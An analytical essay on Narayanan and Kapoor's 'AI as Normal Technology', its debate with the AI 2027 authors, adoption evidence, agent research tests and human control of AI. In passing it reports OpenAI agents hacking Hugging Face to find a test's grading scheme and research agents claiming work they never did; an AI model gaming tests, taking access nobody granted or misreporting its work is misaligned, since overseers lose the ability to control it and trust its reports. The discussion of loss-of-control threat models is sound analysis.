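# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" and the claim that AI agents stay human tools

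## What the authors mean by "normal technology" and by a tool

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and litigation centre at Columbia University, published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that artificial intelligence, like electricity and the internet, is a general-purpose technology that is powerful enough to change most industries, that spreads over decades, and that people and organisations can keep under control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, though some readers mistook the essay for more of the scepticism in their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which is about AI products that do not work as advertised.

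Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea that AI is a kind of new species on its way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The best-known statement of that idea, the scenario *AI 2027*, had come out two weeks before their essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its attitude to risk, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, companies use AI to improve AI, and within two years AI agents outdo people at virtually every task while the United States and China are in an arms race. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, summarising the plot in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), wrote that the AI kills most of humanity with a bioweapon in the mid-2030s if nobody heeds the warnings.

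Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone could accept the description and doubt the prediction, or follow the prescription more strictly because they doubt the prediction. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", they combine the prediction ("can") with the prescription ("should"). They add that keeping control needs neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. If firms began handing decisions wholesale to systems that nobody watches, that would be evidence against the prediction, but the prescription would still apply.

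Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote that they are not addressing whether a given user does better to think of a chatbot as a tool, an intern or a tutor. They use "tool" to describe where control lies between a society and its technology. A tool in this sense need not be simple, narrow or passive.

### The causal chain

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published in September 2025 after five months of misreadings, summarises the argument as a chain of causes. A laboratory trains a more capable model, somebody builds a product on it, people and firms decide to use the product, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change around that use. Benefits and harms arise in the later links, at deployment, and at every link somebody (a product team, a purchasing manager, a regulator) has a chance to shape them. So how fast laboratories improve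 their models matters less than most people suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor think this holds even if AI systems start improving their own design, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, and improving its design will not remove them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology for anyone who already shares their view. I would describe it differently if the word "deployment" had a narrower meaning.

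It covers a hospital that adopts a diagnostic system, where regulators, insurers and wary doctors all have a say. It also covers a laboratory that uses its newest model for its own research, where one company is developer, buyer and user, and hardly anyone outside needs to know. *AI 2027* describes the laboratory case. Few steps separate development from use there, and outsiders have few ways to intervene, so "AI as Normal Technology" depends on a further premise, that gains made inside a laboratory must still pass through the slow steps outside it before they give anyone much power.

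The essay has four parts. Part I distinguishes AI methods from the products built on them and the use of those products, and puts large economic effects decades away. Part II describes a world with far more advanced AI, in which people and organisations remain in control and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. Part III covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user), and places the main defences outside the model, such as email filters and the screening of orders for dangerous biological material. Part IV covers policy.

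The economic and safety arguments share only a few premises. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a reader can accept one and reject the other, and the economic argument has been better received, particularly by people who run AI strategy at companies.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Part IV is mainly about the choice between two policies. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences to build models, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means preparing society for shocks so that they cause harm less often and less severely.

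Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation first on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. They also think nonproliferation would backfire. If thousands of products are built on a few approved models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows machines in the 2000s.

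Their resilience programme has four groups of measures:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building technical expertise in government and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems;
- early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- promoting competition, open model releases and a variety of regulators.

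The first three should help whatever AI turns out to be, but the fourth is a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and they recommend going ahead cautiously while staying ready to reverse course. They see no easy compromise, because defending against superintelligence concentrates control over AI, which is their greatest fear if AI is normal.

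The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, thought they relied too much on resilience. He wanted them to challenge the profits and power of the few companies that own the technology, and found their proposals mild compared with the anger of *AI Snake Oil*. The essay also lists concentration of power as a risk, so the disagreement is over remedies. Ohm has a point, because research funding and warning systems do little to weaken a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved further towards resilience. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit laboratory, STABL, and said that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central".

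### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for what it does. An independent economic participant, by contrast, would earn, own and spend for its own purposes.

The word "autonomous" conflates three questions about AI agents: how much the agent does unsupervised, who can stop it, and for whom it earns and spends money. Suppose a wholesaler's agent reorders stock for a month and nobody reads its messages. The agent does a great deal unsupervised, but the wholesaler can switch it off at any time and owns everything it buys. Now suppose a program keeps its own balance and pays for its own servers, but must ask a human volunteer to approve each payment. The program does almost nothing unsupervised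 and the volunteer can stop it, but it doesn't earn or spend on behalf of any principal.

Narayanan and Kapoor write at length about supervising and stopping AI, but they barely discuss whom an agent earns for. They mostly describe agents as products that are hard to make reliable, with travel booking and customer service as examples. They come closest to the question in their list of policies to avoid, where they object to developers running "AI organizations" made of many agents alongside ordinary ones, instead of fitting agents into existing organisations.

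Narayanan came closer in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He called a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He said that preventing it would take policy, politics and hard work, but did not say that it would be impossible to build. The claim that agents will go on earning for human principals is therefore mostly an inference from what Narayanan and Kapoor say about control, and the program with the volunteer shows where that inference can fail.

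### The limits the authors set

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview and do not try to answer every counter-argument. They describe what they think is the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They leave out military AI, which involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics. They also do not look beyond the world described in Part II. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers, and they decline to guess at the equivalent.

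Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to give probabilities is slightly inconsistent with the rest of their argument. They argue that nobody can put a grounded number on AI catastrophe because there is no class of similar past events to count from, but they rely on such a class, earlier general-purpose technologies, to judge how fast AI will be adopted. A defender could fairly answer that the history of electricity is evidence about how factories change but not about extinction. If so, that history also gives little reassurance about extinction.

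By 2026 Narayanan had explicitly limited the framework, saying in the keynote that it is correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. One such discontinuity would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. He doubted that even this would put everyone out of work.

### When AI would stop being normal

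In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor promised a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop that July where participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, couldn't.

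The central agreement is about "strong AGI", which the signatories define as something like "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, generalise, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology that mostly functions as a tool. They expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, and they think workers whose tasks disappear can probably move to others. Both sides agree that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful.

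Both sides had reservations. Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe a lab can produce strong AGI by making its models larger. They think a system can become that capable only through long feedback from the real world, which limits how quickly it can develop. If strong AGI arrives slowly in this way, their framework may still hold. The *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, each two to four years later than his estimate when they published the scenario.

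Some of this agreement follows from defining strong AGI to include working autonomously and switching to any new task, which nearly guarantees that AI without those abilities will look like a tool. The statement also uses "tool" in a different sense from the essay. The signatories wrote that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". A better model could disprove that claim about ability, but it could not by itself disprove the essay's claim, which is about who holds control.

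The practical agreements are more substantial. All the signatories regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, limiting its power so that it could not cause a catastrophe if it were. They oppose letting current AI autonomously control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, government decisions and technology companies. They want independent audits and more expertise in government. They also agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. This partly closes the gap in the causal chain, because outsiders cannot use a point of leverage they do not know about.

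### Reception and the quarrel over the word

The essay drew attention far beyond computer science. Three *New York Times* opinion pieces discussed it in depth within about a month in 2025, and *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* covered it. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it and began turning the essay into a book. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called it one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI, and added that bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs are also normal for a new technology. Scott Alexander wrote a long rebuttal, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought mostly did not address their arguments. Ohm liked the label mainly because, in his view, it shifts the burden of proof to those who say the coming decades will be unlike anything before.

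Several people who do not expect superintelligence still dislike the label. In Prospect, Zuckerman said he was deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried by the word "normal", because it suggests that AI behaves in ways we understand. His example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, it answered most questions, on any subject, with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Programmers of his generation assumed that the machine was logical and the mistakes were their own, but that assumption no longer holds with AI. The objection mainly challenges the paper's argument about control. It does not weaken the argument about slow adoption and may even strengthen it, since unpredictable products are hard to adopt.

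The political scientist Henry Farrell would instead classify AI as a social technology. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could take in and rearrange human relations in doing so. He says Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those might be. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed this alternative in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026.

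Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, is less friendly to "AI as Normal Technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She thinks the word "normal" repeats the old story that technology inevitably leads to progress, a story that hides whose interests it serves. But she takes the word to mean mainstream and mundane, which the opening lines of "AI as Normal Technology" rule out, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism outright. Her complaint about power is stronger, and similar to Ohm's.

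Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" because they wanted to offer an alternative to the belief that AI is an exception to everything known about technology, and they did not think the plainer title would convey that alternative.

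## Why the authors expect adoption to take decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain that runs from invention (new AI methods) to innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of that use through society). They expect large economic effects to take decades because they think innovation, adoption and diffusion lag far behind invention.

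Their argument has five premises:

1. AI changes the economy only when people use it.
2. Where errors are dangerous, safety testing and regulation hold back use.
3. Elsewhere, use spreads only as fast as people and organisations change their habits.
4. Products for consequential work must learn from real use, and they learn slowly because mistakes are expensive and nobody has written down much of the necessary knowledge.
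5. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, overstate how useful a model is at work, so observers expect the effects too soon.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The evidence on safety comes mostly from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, in which Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and none used the modern methods behind chatbots. Complex models are harder to check before use. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool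 could use a diagnosis that a doctor had, in effect, already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about organisations on the economic historian Paul David's study of electric factories. Productivity statistics showed little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power anywhere on the floor and rearranged the whole building around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared those first owners to companies that now hope to use AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for staff. He thinks the equivalent rearrangement has not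 really begun, even in software engineering, an early adopter of agents.

Learning from use is also slow when mistakes can harm people. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed harder driving, which produced better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss how developers have to wait for data, and how people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms may refuse to share sensitive data, so a product may have to learn the same job again in each organisation.

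Narayanan and Kapoor use the bar exam as an example of a misleading benchmark. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to turn into a test because it takes judgement and has no single right answer.

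### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a major barrier to useful agents has been a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that an agent may be able to do a task but not do it dependably. In the keynote Narayanan gave the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds on the same seven kinds of invoice out of ten, a firm can hand it those seven. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on any invoice, someone has to check them all. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

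Narayanan's team therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy, testing whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways that are recoverable. Across models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, automated, and fit for high-stakes work.

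This is good evidence against handing whole jobs to agents, but it is weaker for work that is easy to check. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code and throw away what fails, so an unreliable agent may still save a lot of time.

### What the usage figures measure

Narayanan and Kapoor cite researchers who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. From this, the researchers estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

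Dividing the productivity gain by the share of working hours spent using AI gives 25% at both ends of the range, so an hour of work with AI produces the same output as 75 minutes without it. Averaged over all workers, a 40-hour week includes 12 to 84 minutes of AI use, which yields 3 to 21 minutes' worth of extra work. Because the ratio is the same at both ends, the range reflects uncertainty about how long people use AI, not about how much it helps. At the same ratio, raising productivity by 10% would require people to use AI for 40% of their working hours.

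These figures are more than two years old and describe people typing into chatbots, so they are a poor guide to agents. If a worker spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then runs overnight, a survey of working time records only the ten minutes.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction jobs were 319,000 above trend. Narayanan doubts that AI caused even these layoffs, at least in software. In every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI.

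Narayanan explains why software jobs have survived by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work, so if AI makes it ten times faster and changes nothing else, a project that took 30 days takes 21, and engineers become about 1.4 times as productive. He also points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted their near-extinction, and that translators' employment has stayed roughly stable. This evidence fits slow change, but it would also fit fast change that had not yet started, since few jobs would disappear until agents could do the deciding and delivering too.

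### The objection from the boldest users

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. They say that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. In their view, risk scores and sepsis tools were central to the debate in the 2010s because little else worked. A doctor can paste a treatment plan into a language model and ask what is missing, without going through a purchasing committee. Many workers use language models even when company policy forbids it.

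Alexander cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, lawyers' use of AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. He also denies that caution is widespread. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

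Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

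Both sides cite a figure for doctors who consult a chatbot about patients, and one figure is six times the other. The surveys must differ in their questions or their respondents. Even if the two sides agreed on a figure, they could measure adoption differently. Alexander would count a doctor who uses a chatbot to check one treatment plan a week as an adopter, a survey of working hours would record a few minutes of use, and someone studying how hospitals organise care would see no change. Alexander objects to measuring adoption in minutes because Amazon has changed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it.

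The "thinking" models also support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than they suggest. In the same guide, they report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Until then, users had to pick the model from a menu, and one product update removed that obstacle. Reorganising a hospital is harder, but some of what looks like people being slow to change their habits may be poor design that a company can fix in a week.

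Alexander's other argument would hold even if most firms took decades to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, only three groups need to adopt it quickly: the AI laboratories, the government and the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not analyse. Politicians' staff can use a chatbot without reorganising anything, and laboratories face little regulation and know AI better than anyone. Alexander expects that a laboratory that built superintelligence would use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

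### Self-driving cars as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use self-driving cars as an example, and by 2026 there was a lot of data to judge it by. Waymo, the leading company, was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about one for every 700 people in the United States. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo had found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

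On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which did not yet have a fix.

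This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The cars had a better average record than human drivers, but a regulator stopped part of the service because they handled some rare situations badly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not always welcome such caution. When Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL in November 2026, they gave resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake.

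Alexander argues instead that self-driving cars took decades because current AI learns little from each hour of experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and he sees no reason why AI should remain so much slower. He may be right about learning, but a company must also prove that its cars are safe. Serious crashes are rare, so this takes many millions of miles, however quickly the software learned. It is less clear how far the case generalises, because a car can kill a pedestrian and needs a permit, whereas an agent that writes code or reconciles accounts usually needs only its user's permission.

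### Recursive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project calls recursive self-improvement its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement between 2027 and 2035 and come out able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say it cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. Alexander agrees that the process will be continuous but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

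Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to adoption lie outside the laboratory. A better model does not shorten a clinical trial, which may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. They also doubt that more research automatically means more progress, because AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

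Narayanan and Kapoor have become more willing to say what would prove them wrong. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan made the same concession more openly in a July 2026 keynote, where he also asked what a company would mean by announcing recursive self-improvement. At one extreme, it could mean that a model suggests changes to its own design and software keeps whatever scores better, a process researchers have automated for years. At the other, it could mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He expects the modest version to speed up work whose results a computer can check.

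### Can agents do AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to measure how close the ambitious version is. They help run CRUX, a series of long, realistic tests of agents. In the first, which they described in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, then gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

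Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a more impressive result in *TasteVal* using a different method. They tested how well a model designs experiments and interprets the outcomes when the problem is fixed and another program does the coding.

| | CRUX | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the open question behind an unpublished paper, and write it up | Raise the score on a set research problem |
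| Number of tasks | 2 | 8 |
| Coding | The agent's own | A separate coding agent, the same for every model |
| Resources | Six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time | 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first |
| Human yardstick | The original authors, as reviewers | The best attempt on each task among 24 experts |
| Main or best model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
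| Result | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) |

The CRUX agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all of the team members surveyed beforehand had thought the agents couldn't do this. But the agents' judgement was poor. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own automated reviews kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats.

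The sample was small, at two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a public position to defend. To offset these weaknesses, Kirgis and colleagues recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, released the reviews, and repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own agent software, where the model failed in much the same ways.

In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing that the best expert used to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the gain carries over to real laboratories, they will get more research from each chip, which is how a self-improvement loop would begin. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the final scores, where the doubling time stayed at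 about 14.6 months.

The results are compatible, because TasteVal supplies a score to aim at, while the CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so a few months of progress may explain some of the difference.

Other work from late 2026 suggests that age is not the whole explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents could measure their success numerically. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports that nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on scientists' open problems, and that none of the papers met all the scientists' conditions. Most failed an integrity check, often because the agents claimed work they had never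 done. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to choose better questions.

Hall and Myers also note how quickly AI has been solving very hard open problems in mathematics. This progress counts against Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of scientific invention. It fits better with his distinction between checkable and uncheckable work, since a computer can check a proof.

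OpenAI's own figures are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

How much this slows progress depends on the share of AI research that agents can take over. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. They say that even a hundredfold speed-up of some parts would therefore speed up the whole only slightly. If half the work becomes a hundred times faster, the whole becomes just under twice as fast. If 90% does, the whole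 becomes about nine times as fast, which would compress a decade of research into little more than a year. So the law supports them only if the open-ended part of research is large, and they admit they do not know whether open-ended research is essential to recursive self-improvement.

The first item on the research agenda of STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, is to measure progress towards that point. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the CRUX tests regularly with better models and agent software. They also want to ease the bottlenecks their forecast depends on, for example by finding out whether regulators could safely speed up drug testing. If they succeed, AI will spread sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

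## Why the authors expect people to stay in control

AI could spread much faster than electricity did and still stay under human control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system can do great harm only if it has power, which takes access and permission as well as ability. They expect that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI, so people can keep it in check, and many ways of doing this take less work than approving every action. They expect firms to use those methods because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important.

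### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate, because they have better tools and more knowledge. So Narayanan and Kapoor think it misses the point to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a person. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show has their premise as its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

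In the feared loss of control, AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, and then people can no longer control them. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which tries to make powerful AI aim at what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. For example, a model that is very capable at banking tasks still cannot move money out of an account it has no way to access.

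But some capabilities are ways of getting access. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the grading scheme for a test they were taking. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) judge that known control methods would have prevented this. Still, the agents used their hacking ability to get access that nobody had given them.

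Narayanan told Cotra he would be convinced that some level of AI capability might be too dangerous to build if attackers gained on defenders in cybersecurity as models improved. He saw no sign of that at the time. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought such a shift plausible enough to call for urgent action. They treat hacking as a specific risk with unusual properties and do not accept that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. That position is reasonable, but it means the gap between capability and power is narrowest in a field where models have improved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

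### How far AI can outdo people

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They think few real tasks are like chess, where speed matters and machines easily beat people. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to the limit.

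The AI Futures Project sees no reason why that limit should lie at the human level. In 1980, someone would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found better forecasters and better ways of combining their guesses. Alexander and his colleagues also answer the objection that superintelligence is an incoherent idea by citing a half-serious 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. It uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human, since size has several dimensions and a long, thin snake is hard to rank.

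The comparison with people who use AI is also weaker evidence of human control than it seems. A person can always copy the AI's answer, so the pair need never do worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". A team in which the person defers is as strong as the AI, but the person isn't controlling anything.

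Mathematics is now the hardest field to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would far surpass people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that work with the company's model Claude had led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The forecaster de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he doubted whether language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge on their own until they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

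Speed alone doesn't explain such results, since mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a proof's validity doesn't depend on chance, so their limit never applied to mathematics. They could add that a person worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, and that a proof of the generalised hypothesis, made without AI, appeared on the same day. But finding flaws in software is more like mathematics than like predicting elections, and a software flaw, unlike a theorem, may give whoever finds it access to a system.

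### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between professional forecasters and automated ones, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots has scored against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

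| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result against ten professionals was effectively a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individuals are still human. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

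According to de Neufville, the Forecasting Research Institute also found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own test in July. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had been skeptical a year earlier, when he wrote that the best models could not compete. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports a bolder claim from a start-up founder, who says their AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose bots lost money had less reason to report their results.

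The prediction still stands, but AI is much closer to disproving it than it was in 2025. AI has caught up with the professionals but has not clearly passed them. If the bots stay level with them for several more seasons, that will be good evidence for a limit near the human level. The overall average also includes questions outside geopolitics, where the prediction doesn't apply.

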